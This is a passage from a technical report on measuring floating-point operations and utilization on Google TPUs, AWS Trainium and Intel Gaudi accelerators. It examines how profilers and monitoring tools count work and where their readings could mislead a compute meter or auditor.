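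OpenXLA describes a unit's utilization as the fraction of cycles in which it was busy. The calculation divides the number of instructions by the maximum possible number, so it measures an instruction rate. For the matrix unit, this rate equals the fraction of busy cycles if every instruction occupies the unit for exactly eight cycles. A matmul instruction that multiplies mostly padding raises the percentage as much as one that multiplies useful numbers.

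Google's *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf*, the blog post that introduced the tool on 23 March 2026, gives a slightly different description. Its example is an "average MXU bus utilization of 7.3%", which the tool derives from "raw bus activity" (a bus carries data between parts of the chip). This may be a separate metric or just a loose name for the instruction rate.

### How much arithmetic is in one instruction

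Converting the instruction rate to FLOP takes one more number:

matrix FLOP = matmul instructions × FLOP per instruction

AMD publishes the corresponding number for its operation counters, which is 512. OpenXLA's page has the formula for utilization but no FLOP per instruction.

We can make a reasonable guess at the FLOP count from the number of instructions. The TPU v2's 128 × 128 grid does 32,768 FLOP per tick. If one instruction keeps the whole grid busy for eight ticks, it does 262,144 FLOP, and the 50,000 instructions in the example do 13.1 billion. A 256 × 256 grid would do four times as much per instruction, or 52.4 billion FLOP for the same 50,000 instructions. Utilization would be 50% in both cases.

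A user could check the guess by running the 4,096-wide multiplication and reading count_matmul, which should rise by 524,288 with a 128 × 128 grid or by 131,072 with a 256 × 256 grid. Any other result would mean the guess is wrong, but dividing 137 billion by the increase would still give a usable conversion factor for that chip.

The test would have to cover cores with more than one matrix unit, because count_matmul might add up the instructions for all the units or cover only one. It would also have to cover different number formats, because the factor may depend on the format. An 8-bit instruction could do twice as much arithmetic as a 16-bit one. A matrix unit that can only multiply bf16 numbers would have to split 32-bit numbers into pieces and multiply them in several passes, so the counter would rise several times as much for the same matrices. If a program mixed formats, a single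 counter for all of them would not be enough to work out the total arithmetic.

Even with the right factor, the total would include padding, as it does when one multiplies busy ticks by the grid size.

The same difficulties arise on Nvidia's chips. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) estimate FLOP utilization from the activity of the matrix unit's pipeline and the clock frequency. To characterise this approximation, they ran controlled matrix multiplications on the H100 and GB200 in several number formats. They list five issues: padding at the edges of tiles, differences between number formats, arithmetic outside the matrix unit, and two issues with the clock, one of which is noise in its readings.

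Clock errors matter less for a meter that totals FLOP, because the total depends only on the number of instructions and the FLOP in each. Calculating a rate in FLOP/s also requires knowing how long the cycles lasted.

### Reading the counters every microsecond

A normal recording clears the TPU's counters at the beginning and reads them once at the end, so it gives only totals for the whole period. On TPU v7 (Ironwood) and later chips, XProf can also read selected counters repeatedly while the program runs and plot them on the timeline. Google announced this feature in its June post. According to OpenXLA's *XProf Kernel User Guide*, the shortest interval between readings is 1 microsecond and the default is 10,000 microseconds. A simple preset reads some standard counters every microsecond.

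Google calls this "sampling", but it consists of reading running counters at intervals, so in principle it misses no events.

Google illustrates the feature with a matrix multiplication in which the matrix unit often had to wait for data. A counter called sync_wait showed large spikes. Triple buffering, which loads the next blocks of data while the matrix unit works on the current one, cut the run time from 125.5 to 88 microseconds. If the matrix shapes stayed the same, the matrix unit executed about as many matmul instructions in less time, so its average utilization rose by about 43%.

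The plots are easy to misread because the height of a track represents a raw count, which the user has to convert to a percentage. In Google's example, a counter rises by 100 cycles during 500 nanoseconds, which is about 1,000 cycles at 2 GHz, so the utilization is 10%. This calculation works for a counter of busy cycles, but count_matmul counts instructions that each account for eight cycles. If it rose by 100 in the same time, the matrix unit would be 80% busy. The percentage also depends on the clock speed. At 1.5 GHz, 500 nanoseconds contain only 750 cycles, so 100 busy cycles would mean 13% utilization.

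XProf can sample up to 28 counters per core. In Google's diagram, this limit applies to four SparseCores, which are smaller processors beside the TPU's main core. It isn't clear whether the main core, which contains the matrix unit, has the same limit.

Reading 28 counters of 64 bits every microsecond would produce 224 megabytes per second for each core, so XProf lets users record fewer bits per counter. The guide's example uses 16 bits, which can hold 65,536 different values. That is enough at the shortest interval, one microsecond, because a 2 GHz core runs only 2,000 cycles in that time. But if a user copied this setting and kept the default interval, 20 million cycles would pass between readings, and a 16-bit count of busy cycles could wrap around 305 times without leaving any sign. The default width of 64 bits avoids this.

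XProf can also read the counters at events such as the start or end of a custom kernel. Users can therefore attribute counts to a single kernel, much as they can with AMD's dispatch counting, and the method works for periods shorter than a microsecond.

Another new display in XProf shows how a TPU core uses its instruction slots. In every clock cycle, the core issues a "bundle" of instructions, with slots for the matrix unit, the vector units and so on. XProf can show when a block of bundles ran and how fully it used each slot. Google's two posts contradict each other about how this display is produced. The March post contrasts it with static compiler estimates, whereas the June post attributes the slot utilization to static analysis.

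Most likely, the times are measured and the slot percentages come from the compiled program. Suppose a block has 1,000 bundles that should keep the matrix unit busy for 800 cycles. The static figure is 80%. If the core has to wait for memory and takes 2,000 cycles, the matrix unit is busy only 40% of the time, which the sampled counters would show.

### Over 16,000 counters and seven formulas

Google's June post ranks XProf's metrics in a "Hierarchy of Trust". Readings from hardware registers rank highest, and Google labels them "100% Trustworthy". Estimates that depend on XLA's cost model rank lower, and users should treat them with caution, especially if they write their own kernels. XProf's FLOP rates for individual operations use the same cost model, so by this logic they belong on the lower level.

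| Reading in XProf | Where the amount of work comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP rate of an operation | Compiler's estimate | FLOP/s |
| Normalized FLOP rate | Compiler's estimate, adjusted for number format | bf16-equivalent FLOP/s |
| Most points on the roofline chart | Compiler's estimate | FLOP/s |
| One program-level point on the roofline chart | Hardware counters, with no published conversion | FLOP/s |
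| Matrix unit on the overview page | Hardware counters, with no published formula | Percentage |
| Matrix unit in the Utilization Viewer | The counter count_matmul | Percentage of the highest instruction rate |
| Slots in instruction bundles | Compiled program, with measured start and end times | Percentage |

The ranking is good advice for a programmer trying to speed up a kernel. But even an accurate count can mislead someone who doesn't know what event the register counts, and the public documentation doesn't define the events for most of the TPU's counters.

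XProf's counter table gives access to more than 16,000 raw counters. OpenXLA's *Perf Counters* lists the table's four columns as the row number, the counter's name, its decimal value, and its hexadecimal value. The table has no column for definitions. The names are long internal labels, and the user guide suggests finding the main core's counters by searching for "vf_chip_die0_tc_tcs_tc_misc_tcs_stats_tcs_stats_counters".

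The main exceptions are the nine counters in the Utilization Viewer's formulas, since the formula and a name like count_matmul together make it fairly clear what each one measures. XProf also offers five ready-made sets of counters, including one for "compute analysis" on the main core. The guide describes each set's purpose but doesn't list its counters.

XProf's source code is public and may show how the tool uses other counters. This would help a researcher, but a regulator would want a definition that Google had committed to keeping. AMD lists only about 200 counters and briefly defines each one, which is much more useful for metering. The figure of 16,000 probably includes many copies of the same counter, because the names contain die and core numbers.

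To sample a counter, a user has to give its index, which according to the guide is its row number in the table minus one. If a new chip or release added a row, the same index could refer to a different counter, and an old configuration file would record the wrong event. OpenXLA offers the counter table and the Utilization Viewer only in its nightly builds, which contain the developers' latest changes.

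Neither Google's June post nor OpenXLA's page on the table lists the counters that each TPU generation has. Repeated sampling starts with v7. Older TPUs probably have at least the counters behind the overview page's percentage for the matrix unit, because OpenXLA states that all accelerators provide hardware counters and the percentage isn't restricted to certain generations. The Utilization Viewer's formulas are for a chip with two "Tensor Nodes", but its generation isn't named. A TPU with a different matrix unit might need another constant in the formula, because it might not accept one instruction every eight cycles.

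### Leaving the recorder on

In its March post, Google introduced continuous profiling, which it compares to a flight recorder. The host computer keeps about the last 90 seconds of performance data in a buffer of roughly 2 GB, where new data overwrite the oldest. If a training run suddenly slows down, the programmer can save a snapshot that includes the time just before the slowdown. A small service also records the chip's voltage and frequency state and checks whether any trace data were lost.

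The user decides whether this is on, although Google describes it as "always-on". OpenXLA's *Profiling JAX computations with XProf* gives separate commands for starting and stopping it, and the program has to be running a profiler server. Google's Cloud Monitoring service separately provides coarser readings.

The buffer is also far too short for a meter. At 2 GB per 90 seconds, keeping all the data for a month would take nearly 58 terabytes per host. But a meter wouldn't need all of it, and saving one 64-bit counter once a minute takes less than 12 kilobytes a day.

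TPUs may have an advantage over AMD's chips because a meter probably wouldn't have to compete with programmers for a few registers. XProf can read the whole table at the end of a recording, which suggests that the counters all run at the same time. However, a normal recording clears the counters when it starts. If this resets the registers themselves, a meter that read them once a minute would miss up to a minute of work whenever someone started a profile. It would also have to recognise the reset, or it might calculate a negative amount of computation.

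The MLSys paper *XProf* (Hundt, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) puts the profiling overhead for the workload below 1%. OpenXLA's main documentation page for the project, also titled *XProf*, says the overhead during recording is typically less than 1% on TPUs and less than 5% on GPUs.

Hundt and colleagues' conference poster gives more precise figures, with CPU overhead of less than 0.28% for TPUs and about 2.3% for GPUs "during intensive LLM execution". The slides of the talk put "host collection overhead" on state-of-the-art models well below 0.3% for TPUs. These figures therefore describe extra work for the host computer, which can differ from how much the model slows down. Neither the poster nor the slides name the models, the TPU generation or the trace settings.

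These percentages may not hold for counter sampling at 1-microsecond intervals, because XProf's device trace on a TPU records only XLA operations by default, and sampling 28 counters a million times per second could produce much more data. For continuous profiling, Google reports an overhead of about 7 microseconds of CPU time per packet of data. At 1,000 packets per second, that would use 0.7% of one CPU core, but Google doesn't publish the packet rate. A meter that read a few counters once a minute should add much less overhead than any of these recordings.

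## AWS Trainium: a continuous FLOP reading with an undocumented origin

Trainium is an AI accelerator from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Its monitoring tool prints a FLOP/s figure for each core every five seconds while it runs. AMD and Google provide such figures only through their profilers, so Trainium's tool is the closest of the three to a continuous meter. But AWS's guide to the tool and its driver release notes don't explain whether the chip counts the operations or software calculates them from the compiled program.

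### What neuron-monitor prints

Neuron is AWS's software for its two AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia. The Neuron compiler turns a model into a program for the chip. The Neuron runtime, a library on the host computer, loads the program onto the chip's cores (NeuronCores) and starts each execution. The monitoring tool, neuron-monitor, runs alongside and prints reports that other software can read. AWS supplies scripts that pass these reports to two common monitoring systems, so a data centre could store them for months.

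The report gives two numbers per core for each program using the chip. AWS's *Neuron Monitor User Guide* defines "neuroncore_utilization" as the core's utilization in percent, and "flops" as the "number of floating point operations per second during the captured period". It does not specify whether a multiply-add counts as two operations, whether arithmetic outside the matrix unit counts, or whether 8-bit operations count in full. The edition for version 2.32.0 of the Neuron software has the same wording. The example value for "flops", 1234567891011, is the numbers from 1 to 11 written in a row, so it does not indicate what a real chip would show.

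Despite its name, "flops" is a rate, so a total takes one more step:

FLOP in the period = flops × period

Suppose a core does the 4,096-wide multiplication 1,000 times in five seconds. That is 137 trillion FLOP, so the tool should print about 27.5 trillion FLOP per second. The period is five seconds by default, but its actual length varies, and in one of AWS's examples it is 5.35 seconds. Multiplying that example's rate by 5 would undercount the work by about 7%, but the tool prints the actual length with each group of readings, so this mistake is easy to avoid.

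Other gaps are harder to close. The report covers the cores "that were active when the data was captured". If AWS means this literally, the report omits a core that finished its work a second before the reading, including anything that core did earlier in the period. An operator can also restrict the tool to programs with certain tags. Whoever starts a program chooses its tag, so a meter would have to run without this filter.

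The report also has a group called "neuron_hw_counters", but its four numbers for each chip count memory errors, not operations.

### Where the FLOP figure could come from

The Neuron driver also publishes readings through sysfs, a part of Linux that presents driver information as small files. AWS's *Neuron Driver Release Notes* list a new file, flop_count, in version 2.12.11.0 of 28 August 2023. The name suggests a running total, which is what a meter needs, but the notes don't explain what resets the file to zero or how the driver gets the number.

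The FLOP reading has two plausible origins. The chip may have a counter that rises as the matrix unit works. Alternatively, the compiler may store the program's FLOP count in the compiled file, and the runtime may add that count to a total after each execution.

The compiler's figure seems the more likely source of the FLOP reading. On Trainium2, neuron-monitor can treat two physical cores as one logical core, and it then reports utilization for each physical core but "flops" only for the pair. This fits a figure from the compiled program, which belongs to the logical core that runs it, better than a hardware counter, which would naturally belong to a physical core. Bindplane's *AWS Neuron*, the documentation for a third-party monitoring product, also supports this explanation. It states that the Neuron runtime produces the utilization and FLOP readings, and only while a program is executing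 a model.

None of this is proof, because the runtime could be reading a hardware counter and passing the result on. AWS's separate guide to the sysfs files, listed in *System Tools*, may have a fuller definition. The driver's source code, which is open source under GPL2, may also help. But if the driver only receives the number from the runtime, its code won't show how the runtime calculates it.

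Someone with access to a Trainium machine could tell the two explanations apart by experiment:

| Test | Result with a hardware counter | Result with the compiler's figure |
|---|---|---|
| One execution lasts ten seconds, with a reading every second | Ten similar readings | Probably nine zeros and one reading ten times as high |
| An execution fails halfway through | About half the usual FLOP | All of the usual FLOP or none |
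| A loop runs more often for some inputs than for others | More FLOP when the loop runs more often | The same FLOP every time |

The reading's origin matters most for unusual programs. For an ordinary matrix multiplication, both methods should give 137 billion FLOP, apart from padding. A compiler's figure could be wrong for loops of unknown length, and it might omit custom kernels, as XLA's cost model can on TPUs.

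Two more sysfs readings, both added in driver version 2.21.37.0 (19 May 2025), could serve as a rough check on the FLOP figure. One is the duration of the current execution in microseconds, and the other is the chip's power draw over the past minute as a percentage of its maximum. If a chip drew 90% of its maximum power for an hour but reported hardly any FLOP, an auditor would have reason to ask why. Bindplane notes that every user of the machine can read the sysfs files without special permission, though whoever administers the machine controls the software that produces them.

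### One logical core at 42%

AWS's example for Trainium2 shows a logical core with a utilization of 42.01%. Its two physical cores are at 21.01% and 63.01%, and the logical figure is their mean:

(21.01 + 63.01) / 2 = 42.01

A programmer would want to know how the work is split between the cores, but the mean would be the same if both were at 42.01% or if one were at 84.02% and the other at zero. If the reported percentages are shares of time, one core worked for 21 seconds out of every 100 and the other for 63. Splitting the work evenly would bring both to 42 seconds, so a program that has to wait for the busier core could save up to 21 seconds.

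A tool that counted the logical core as busy whenever either of its two cores was busy would report a higher figure than AWS's average for the same activity. The reading would range from 63%, if the quieter core worked only while the other one did, to 84%, or twice AWS's figure, if the two never worked at the same time.

Using the mean doesn't distort the total, because multiplying it by the peak rate of two cores gives the same result as adding up the cores separately. But miscounting the cores could. Users can choose how many physical cores form a logical one, and someone who gave a pair the peak rate of a single core would halve the total. AWS's example lists 16 chips with four "NeuronCores" each and a logical core size of two, but the guide doesn't make clear whether these four are physical or logical cores. An auditor would have to check the chip's specifications before calculating a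 peak.

The guide lists Trainium3 among the chips it covers but describes the breakdown by physical core as available only on Trainium2. Trainium3 users may see only the average, or the text may be out of date, since it still calls the Trainium2 machines "newly launched".

### Neuron Explorer records instructions

For more detail, programmers use Neuron Explorer, the successor to neuron-profile and other AWS profilers. It can record the host computer (a system profile) or the chip (a device profile).

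A device profile starts with the compiled program, which AWS's *Neuron Explorer Glossary* calls a NEFF file. While the program runs, the hardware sends notifications to a reserved part of the chip's memory. They record instructions, data transfers, and semaphores, the signals that parts of the chip use to wait for one another. The profiler saves these notifications in a second file, in NTFF format. Neuron Explorer then matches the two files to show which line of the model's code led to each instruction and how long the instruction took. A recording can cover one execution of the program or a whole session.

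Explorer gives the FLOP in two forms. AWS defines "raw_flops" as the "literal number of floating-point operations executed by hardware", which is much clearer than the definition for neuron-monitor. The glossary doesn't explain how Explorer obtains the number. Explorer may calculate it from the trace, which includes each matrix instruction with its operands. If so, a lost notification would lower the total. Explorer keeps a table of warnings from when it processed a recording, and AWS's *Profile Parquet Schema Reference* recommends checking it first, because the warnings can point to problems with the data.

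The other form, "adjusted_flops", adjusts for the number format in essentially the same way as XProf's normalized FLOP, and it has the same drawback for a meter. When both inputs are 8-bit floating point (FP8), Explorer counts each operation as half. When one input is FP8 and the other is bfloat16, the hardware runs only at bfloat16 speed, so Explorer counts each operation in full.

It isn't clear which of these forms, if either, matches the "flops" that neuron-monitor prints. For a model that does all its matrix arithmetic in FP8, the two forms would give totals that differ by a factor of two. Running the same multiplication in both formats would settle it.

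### An active engine can do little arithmetic

A NeuronCore has several engines that work in parallel. The Tensor Engine is a systolic array for matrix multiplication. The Vector and Scalar Engines do most of the remaining arithmetic, and another engine runs custom code.

AWS considers an engine active when it is processing at least one instruction, not counting time spent waiting for a semaphore. Explorer merges overlapping instructions to get the active time. Suppose three instructions on the Tensor Engine run from 0 to 10, from 5 to 20 and from 30 to 40 microseconds. Their durations add up to 35 microseconds, but the engine was active for only 30, or 75% of the 40-microsecond period.

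Active time therefore measures only whether an engine is working, as busy ticks do for a systolic array. Both count the time in full even when a matrix fills only part of the hardware, such as some of the Tensor Engine's 128 parallel lanes.

Throttling also reduces how much arithmetic the Tensor Engine can do while it is active. The hardware can cap the engine at a fraction of its peak rate to stay within its power, current and temperature limits. If the cap is 80% for half of a recording and there is none for the other half, the engine can average at most 90% of its peak. Explorer reports this average, so one can correct for throttling in a profile. Someone who had only the active time and multiplied it by the peak rate would overstate the FLOP.

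One form of throttling slows every short burst of work. Trainium2 and Trainium3 start the Tensor Engine at roughly half of its peak and then raise the limit, which prevents a sudden jump in current. According to AWS, reaching full speed takes about 3 microseconds on Trainium2 and 1.6 on Trainium3. If the limit rises evenly, a 3-microsecond burst on Trainium2 can average at most 75% of the peak. If the engine then sits idle long enough, the next burst starts at half speed again. The loss is trivial for long multiplications. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the 4,096-wide multiplication takes about 137 microseconds, and the slow start would add less than one microsecond.

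### MFU and HFU by AWS's definitions

Explorer reports both MFU and HFU, but AWS defines MFU slightly differently from the standard. Its MFU counts only the FLOP that contribute to the model's mathematical result, and excludes padding, transposes and other overhead, while HFU counts all FLOP.

Recomputation is the usual reason the two ratios differ, but AWS doesn't mention it in either definition. Explorer might count it as overhead, but a recomputed multiplication uses the same instructions as the original, so Explorer would need information from the compiler to tell them apart. Suppose padding and transposes add 1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to the earlier training step, in which the chips carried out 8 × 10¹⁶ including recomputation. HFU rises from 53% to 60%. The standard MFU stays at 40%, while Explorer would show 53% if it counts recomputation as useful.

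Transposing a matrix swaps its rows and columns, which requires no arithmetic. But a matrix unit can do it by multiplying the matrix by an identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The hardware then performs real multiplications only to move numbers. If the Tensor Engine transposes a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix this way in blocks of 128 × 128, it does about 4.3 billion FLOP, or 3% as much as multiplying two matrices of the full size. A TPU has a separate unit for transposing matrices, so the same model could show a higher hardware FLOP total on Trainium than on a TPU without doing more useful work.

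Explorer also divides the Tensor Engine's FLOP into categories, with names that are easy to misread:

| Category | What AWS includes in it | Did the operations take place? |
|---|---|---|
| model_flops | Useful matrix operations | Yes |
| transpose_flops | Transposes | Yes |
| active_flops | Capacity lost while the engine was active, for example because tiles were too small | No |
| throttled_flops | Capacity that throttling made unavailable | No |

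These categories only make sense as shares of the operations the engine could have performed. If model_flops is 50%, transpose_flops 5%, active_flops 20% and throttled_flops 10%, the engine carried out 55% of its possible operations, the sum of the first two. Because every name ends in "flops", someone could easily add all four by mistake and get 85%.

The calculated FLOP rate also depends on which measure of time is the denominator. Explorer's "total_time" includes pauses on the chip but excludes work on the host computer. If each training step takes 8 milliseconds on the chip and another 2 on the host, an MFU of 50% over the chip's time is 40% over the whole step. "Total Device Runtime", in the system profile, adds up the execution times of all cores, so two cores that run side by side for ten seconds have a total of twenty seconds. Dividing their combined FLOP by this total gives the average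 rate per core, which is half the rate of the pair.

Explorer and neuron-monitor can report percentages on different scales. In the tables that Explorer saves, most fields whose names end in "_percent" hold fractions, so 0.45 means 45%, whereas in neuron-monitor's output it would mean 0.45%.

### Overhead and changes between versions

AWS designed system profiles to have an overhead below 2%. For device profiles, the glossary gives memory use instead, about 5 GB on Trainium2 for the hardware's notifications, but doesn't specify whether this is per chip or per core. The chips in AWS's monitoring example have 103 GB each, so the profiler would take about 5% of the memory if the figure is per chip, or nearly 20% if it is per core, with four cores per chip. Either could be a problem for a model that almost fills the memory. Labelling data transfers with the names of the matrices they carry also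 adds traffic.

AWS often changes the data format of Neuron Explorer, which supports Trainium3. It numbers the format separately from the software and raises the first number when it makes an incompatible change, such as removing or renaming a field. Version 2.33.0 of the Neuron software uses format 12.0.1, so AWS has made eleven such changes if the numbering started at 1. AWS also changed the system trace format of an earlier profiler, Neuron Profiler 2.0, and users then had to install the runtime and tools from the same release to read new traces.

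An auditor who received such files would also have to check that they recorded a run on a Trainium chip, because the same format can hold performance simulations of a NeuronCore.

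## Intel Gaudi: execution traces and the hl-smi utilization figure

The profiler for Intel's Gaudi accelerators records when each part of the chip was working, and the monitoring tool, hl-smi, prints a utilization percentage, but neither counts operations. Intel's documentation describes the percentage as the share of time the chip was busy, while the open-source Linux driver has a function that calculates utilization from the chip's power draw.

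Intel's data-centre GPUs are a separate product from Gaudi and have their own tools. *Intel Tools on Aurora* (Kwack, 2025) covers VTune, Advisor, unitrace and xpu-smi for Aurora, a supercomputer that uses these GPUs. According to Intel, VTune calculates hardware utilization and reports stalls in the GPU's vector engines. A VTune reading from a GPU is therefore not evidence of what Gaudi can measure.

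### Matrix engines and programmable cores

A Gaudi chip has two kinds of compute engine. The Matrix Multiplication Engines (MMEs) only multiply matrices, and the Tensor Processing Cores (TPCs) are programmable vector processors that do most other arithmetic. *Debunking the CUDA Myth Towards GPU-based AI Systems* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes the second generation, Gaudi 2, which has two MMEs and 24 TPCs. In bfloat16, the MMEs have a combined peak of 432 trillion FLOP/s, and the TPCs add only 11 trillion. Gaudi 3 has nearly the same architecture but higher throughput.

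Each MME is a systolic array of 256 × 256 cells. It is "output-stationary", so each cell keeps one entry of the result and adds to it as values from A and B pass through. Together, the two arrays have 131,072 cells and can do 262,144 FLOP per clock cycle, so the peak rate implies a clock of about 1.65 GHz.

Programmers can write their own kernels for the TPCs but not for the MMEs. They request a matrix multiplication in PyTorch but cannot control how Intel's graph compiler runs it on the MMEs.

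### Recording a trace

Intel's *Profiling Workflow* recommends that Gaudi users start with PyTorch's profiler, which summarises the activity of the chip and the host computer, and then use the Intel Gaudi Profiler to examine the chip in detail.

To use PyTorch's profiler, the programmer adds a few lines of code that select the training steps to record. The example in Intel's *Profiling with PyTorch* skips 20 steps and records the next five. The Gaudi Profiler requires no code changes. The user creates a configuration file with the command hl-prof-config, sets the environment variable HABANA_PROFILE to 1, and starts the program as usual. The example in Intel's introduction to the profiler records the first 20 times the program launches a compiled graph on the chip.

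Recordings have to be short because the trace buffer is small. One mode allows longer recordings by collecting the trace after every piece of work the host sends to the chip. But according to Intel's *Profiling Tips and Tricks*, the chip then starts each piece only when the previous one has finished. Suppose two pieces take 5 milliseconds each and normally overlap, so both finish within 6 milliseconds. In this mode they would take at least 10 milliseconds, and the trace would understate how busy the chip normally is.

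The profiler saves its trace in an HLTV file, which the user opens in a browser. The file can be several gigabytes, and Intel's *Remote Trace Viewer Tool* offers a workaround for traces that exceed the browser viewer's memory. Intel's *Offline Trace Parser Tool* describes a separate command that can merge the file with a trace of the host computer.

The viewer's Trace Analyzer shows the total duration and "MME utilization" of each operation, according to Intel. PyTorch's profiler also shows utilization for the MMEs and TPCs, but *Profiling with PyTorch* gives no formula. The percentage could be the share of time the engine was active, or the FLOP it did as a share of its peak. A user could tell which by running a matrix multiplication that leaves much of the array empty, because only the active-time percentage would stay close to 100%.

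The documented readings of hl-smi include temperature, memory use, power and memory errors, but not the number of operations. The driver has a debug mode for CoreSight, Arm's on-chip tracing technology, and this mode might give access to other hardware counters. With the ordinary tools, a user who wants a FLOP count has to calculate it from the matrix shapes and take only the time from the trace.

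Even the time the MMEs were busy is easy to misread from a trace. In *About MME profiling result with Intel Gaudi Software*, a thread on the Gaudi forum, a user multiplied two 16,384-wide matrices on Gaudi 2 and saw four MME rows in the trace, although the chip has two MMEs. According to the reply, the two logical MMEs consist of four physical ones, each with its own row. If all four rows show activity during the same 2 milliseconds, adding them up gives 8 milliseconds, although the MMEs were busy for only 2.

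The rows also showed the multiplication in slices. Each 16,384-wide matrix takes about 537 MB in bfloat16, but the chip has only 48 MB of fast on-chip memory. The compiler therefore splits the work, so that the chip can fetch data for one slice while the MMEs multiply another. An auditor would have to combine the slices before comparing the trace with the formula 2 × M × N × K.

### Gaudi 2 against the A100

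Lee and colleagues compared Gaudi 2, running version 1.18.0 of the Gaudi software, with Nvidia's A100. They ran bfloat16 matrix multiplications of many shapes and calculated utilization as achieved FLOP/s divided by the chip's peak, so their comparison didn't depend on how Intel defines utilization.

Gaudi 2 reached 429 trillion FLOP/s, or 99.3% of its peak, when multiplying two 8,192-wide matrices. This multiplication takes 1.1 trillion FLOP, so it lasted about 2.6 milliseconds. Across all the shapes tested, utilization averaged 4.5% higher than on the A100. The largest difference was 32%, for 2,048-wide matrices.

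The result surprised the researchers, because large systolic arrays usually perform poorly on matrices that don't match their dimensions. The MMEs can avoid some of this inefficiency by changing shape. They can form two arrays of 256 × 256 cells or join into one array of, for example, 512 × 256 or 1,024 × 128.

Intel doesn't publish details of how Gaudi's matrix multiplication engines (MMEs) change shape, so Lee and colleagues inferred them with the Gaudi Profiler. They fixed K at 16,384, varied M and N, and worked out from the profiles which shape the MMEs had taken for each multiplication. Changing shape improved utilization by up to 15% over what they calculated for two fixed 256 × 256 arrays.

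The map of shapes might not hold for other compiler versions, but there is good evidence for the reconfiguration itself. The reply on the Gaudi forum also lists several shapes for an MME, including 128 × 512 and 512 × 128 in 8-bit floating point.

The study's TPC tests show another reason a busy engine can fall short of its peak. A program that multiplied and then added reached 99% of the TPCs' peak, but programs that only added or only multiplied levelled off at 50%. The peak is presumably calculated as if every instruction were a multiply-add, so a TPC that only adds can be busy all the time and still reach only half of it. The A100's vector units reached almost the same percentages.

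### Why a changing shape complicates the conversion

When a systolic array has a fixed shape, the matrix dimensions are enough to calculate how many cells each multiplication fills. On Gaudi, the compiler chooses the shape, so the calculation also requires knowing that shape.

Suppose A has 1,024 rows and 16,384 columns, and B has 16,384 rows and 128 columns. Multiplying them takes 4.3 billion FLOP. If the MMEs form a 1,024 × 128 array, each cell computes one entry of the result, and the multiplication takes 16,384 ticks, ignoring the time to load the data and fill the array. If they form a 512 × 256 array, the result fills only half of the columns and the MMEs need two passes, or 32,768 ticks. Multiplying busy ticks by 262,144 therefore gives the correct FLOP count for the first array and twice the correct count for the second.

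The compiler would presumably choose the better shape here, but many matrices don't fit any of the available shapes exactly. Lee and colleagues also found that some configurations activate only part of the array. They suggest that the chip may switch off the remaining cells to save energy when the matrices are small. If half of the cells are active, a busy tick can contain at most 131,072 FLOP. A tool could then report 100% utilization of the active cells or 50% of the whole array, and both would be correct.

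To calculate FLOP, a meter that measures only busy time would also have to record the array's shape and the number of active cells for every operation. It would need the clock speed too, to convert time into ticks, but Intel's *Per Device APIs*, the documentation of a library for monitoring Gaudi, marks the MME's current clock speed as "Not supported". Someone who knows the dimensions of every multiplication can calculate the FLOP without this information, because it is 2 × M × N × K whatever the array's shape.

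### A percentage calculated from watts

hl-smi is Gaudi's counterpart to nvidia-smi, and it can print readings continuously, by default every five seconds. Intel's *System Management Interface Tool (hl-smi)* describes the utilization figure as a simple measurement of whether any hardware component was busy over a period of 1,000 milliseconds. The monitoring library has a similar definition, the percentage of the past second during which one or more kernels were running.

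The driver uses a different method. It is called habanalabs, after Habana Labs, the company that developed Gaudi before Intel bought it. In the Linux kernel, its function hl_device_utilization calculates:

utilization = 100 × (current power − idle power) / (maximum power − idle power)

The function treats any power draw below the idle value as idle and any draw above the maximum as the maximum, so the result stays between 0 and 100. It also drops fractions of a percent.

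Elbaz (2021) introduced this formula in a patch sent in March 2021 for the *habanalabs* driver, assuming that power consumption is proportional to the device's "true utilization". Before that, the driver measured busy time. It recorded when the chip went from having no submitted work to having some and when that work ran out, then added up the busy intervals over a period of up to one second.

Elbaz's patch sets the idle power of the first-generation Gaudi at 60 watts and the maximum at 350 watts for one type of card. If such a card draws 205 watts, the result is:

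100 × (205 − 60) / (350 − 60) = 50%

This doesn't mean that the card was doing half of its peak FLOP/s, since moving data also takes power, or that it was busy half of the time. If it had work throughout the second, the old method would have given 100%, so the patch could halve the reading without any change in the workload.

The utilization figure also depends on the card's power limit. Tayar (2022) changed the formula in *habanalabs* to use the current limit, which an administrator can modify, instead of the default maximum. Lowering the limit therefore raises the reported utilization of a card that draws the same power. hl-smi can set a power limit, but only when the chip's security mode is off.

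The idle value can be wrong too. Gabbay reports in *habanalabs/gaudi* that cards in secured mode showed 12–15% utilization while idle, because they draw more power in that mode. He raised their idle value to 97 watts. With the old value of 60 watts, the formula gives 12% for a card drawing 97 watts, which is good evidence that it produced the readings he saw.

| First-generation Gaudi card drawing 205 watts | Idle value | Maximum | Utilization |
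|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 60 W | 350 W | 50% |
| Power limit lowered | 60 W | 250 W | 76% |
| Secured mode | 97 W | 350 W | 42% |
| Old method, with work throughout the period | Not used | Not used | 100% |

For Gaudi 2, the Linux kernel also sets the idle power at 60 watts. If the maximum power is the 600 watts that Lee and colleagues list for the chip, a card drawing 330 watts would show 50% utilization.

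### Which method hl-smi uses

hl-smi probably gets its percentage from this function, because the driver passes the result to other programs that ask for the device's utilization. But neither the driver's code nor Intel's guide confirms this link.

The guide may be out of date. Its example timestamp is from October 2020, five months before Elbaz's patch, and its description fits the old method well. This explanation is less convincing for the monitoring library, since *Per Device APIs* includes a function that requires firmware version 1.21.0 or later. Intel was evidently still extending the library long after the patch, though it could have left an old definition in place. Alternatively, the driver Intel distributes with its own software may differ from the one in the Linux kernel. The kernel version with this formula supports the first two generations of Gaudi but not Gaudi 3, so the newer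 chip may work differently.

Lowering the power limit during a steady workload that keeps the chip busy could settle the question, as long as the limit stays above the chip's power draw. The hl-smi percentage should stay the same if it measures busy time and rise if it comes from the driver's formula.

The power reading would be more useful for a meter than a percentage that changes with the power limit. Lee and colleagues used hl-smi to measure how much power Gaudi 2 drew while running complete AI models. They found that its energy efficiency was 50% higher than the A100's for language models and 28% lower for recommendation systems. The energy needed for a given amount of work therefore depends on the type of model as well as the chip.

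The driver's function requests one power value per call, so readings five seconds apart could miss short bursts of work. Omnia's *Intel Gaudi metrics collected by the Prometheus exporter* lists energy as well as power. If the energy figure is a running total, it would include the energy used between readings, but in joules rather than FLOP.

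## Huawei Ascend and other Chinese accelerators

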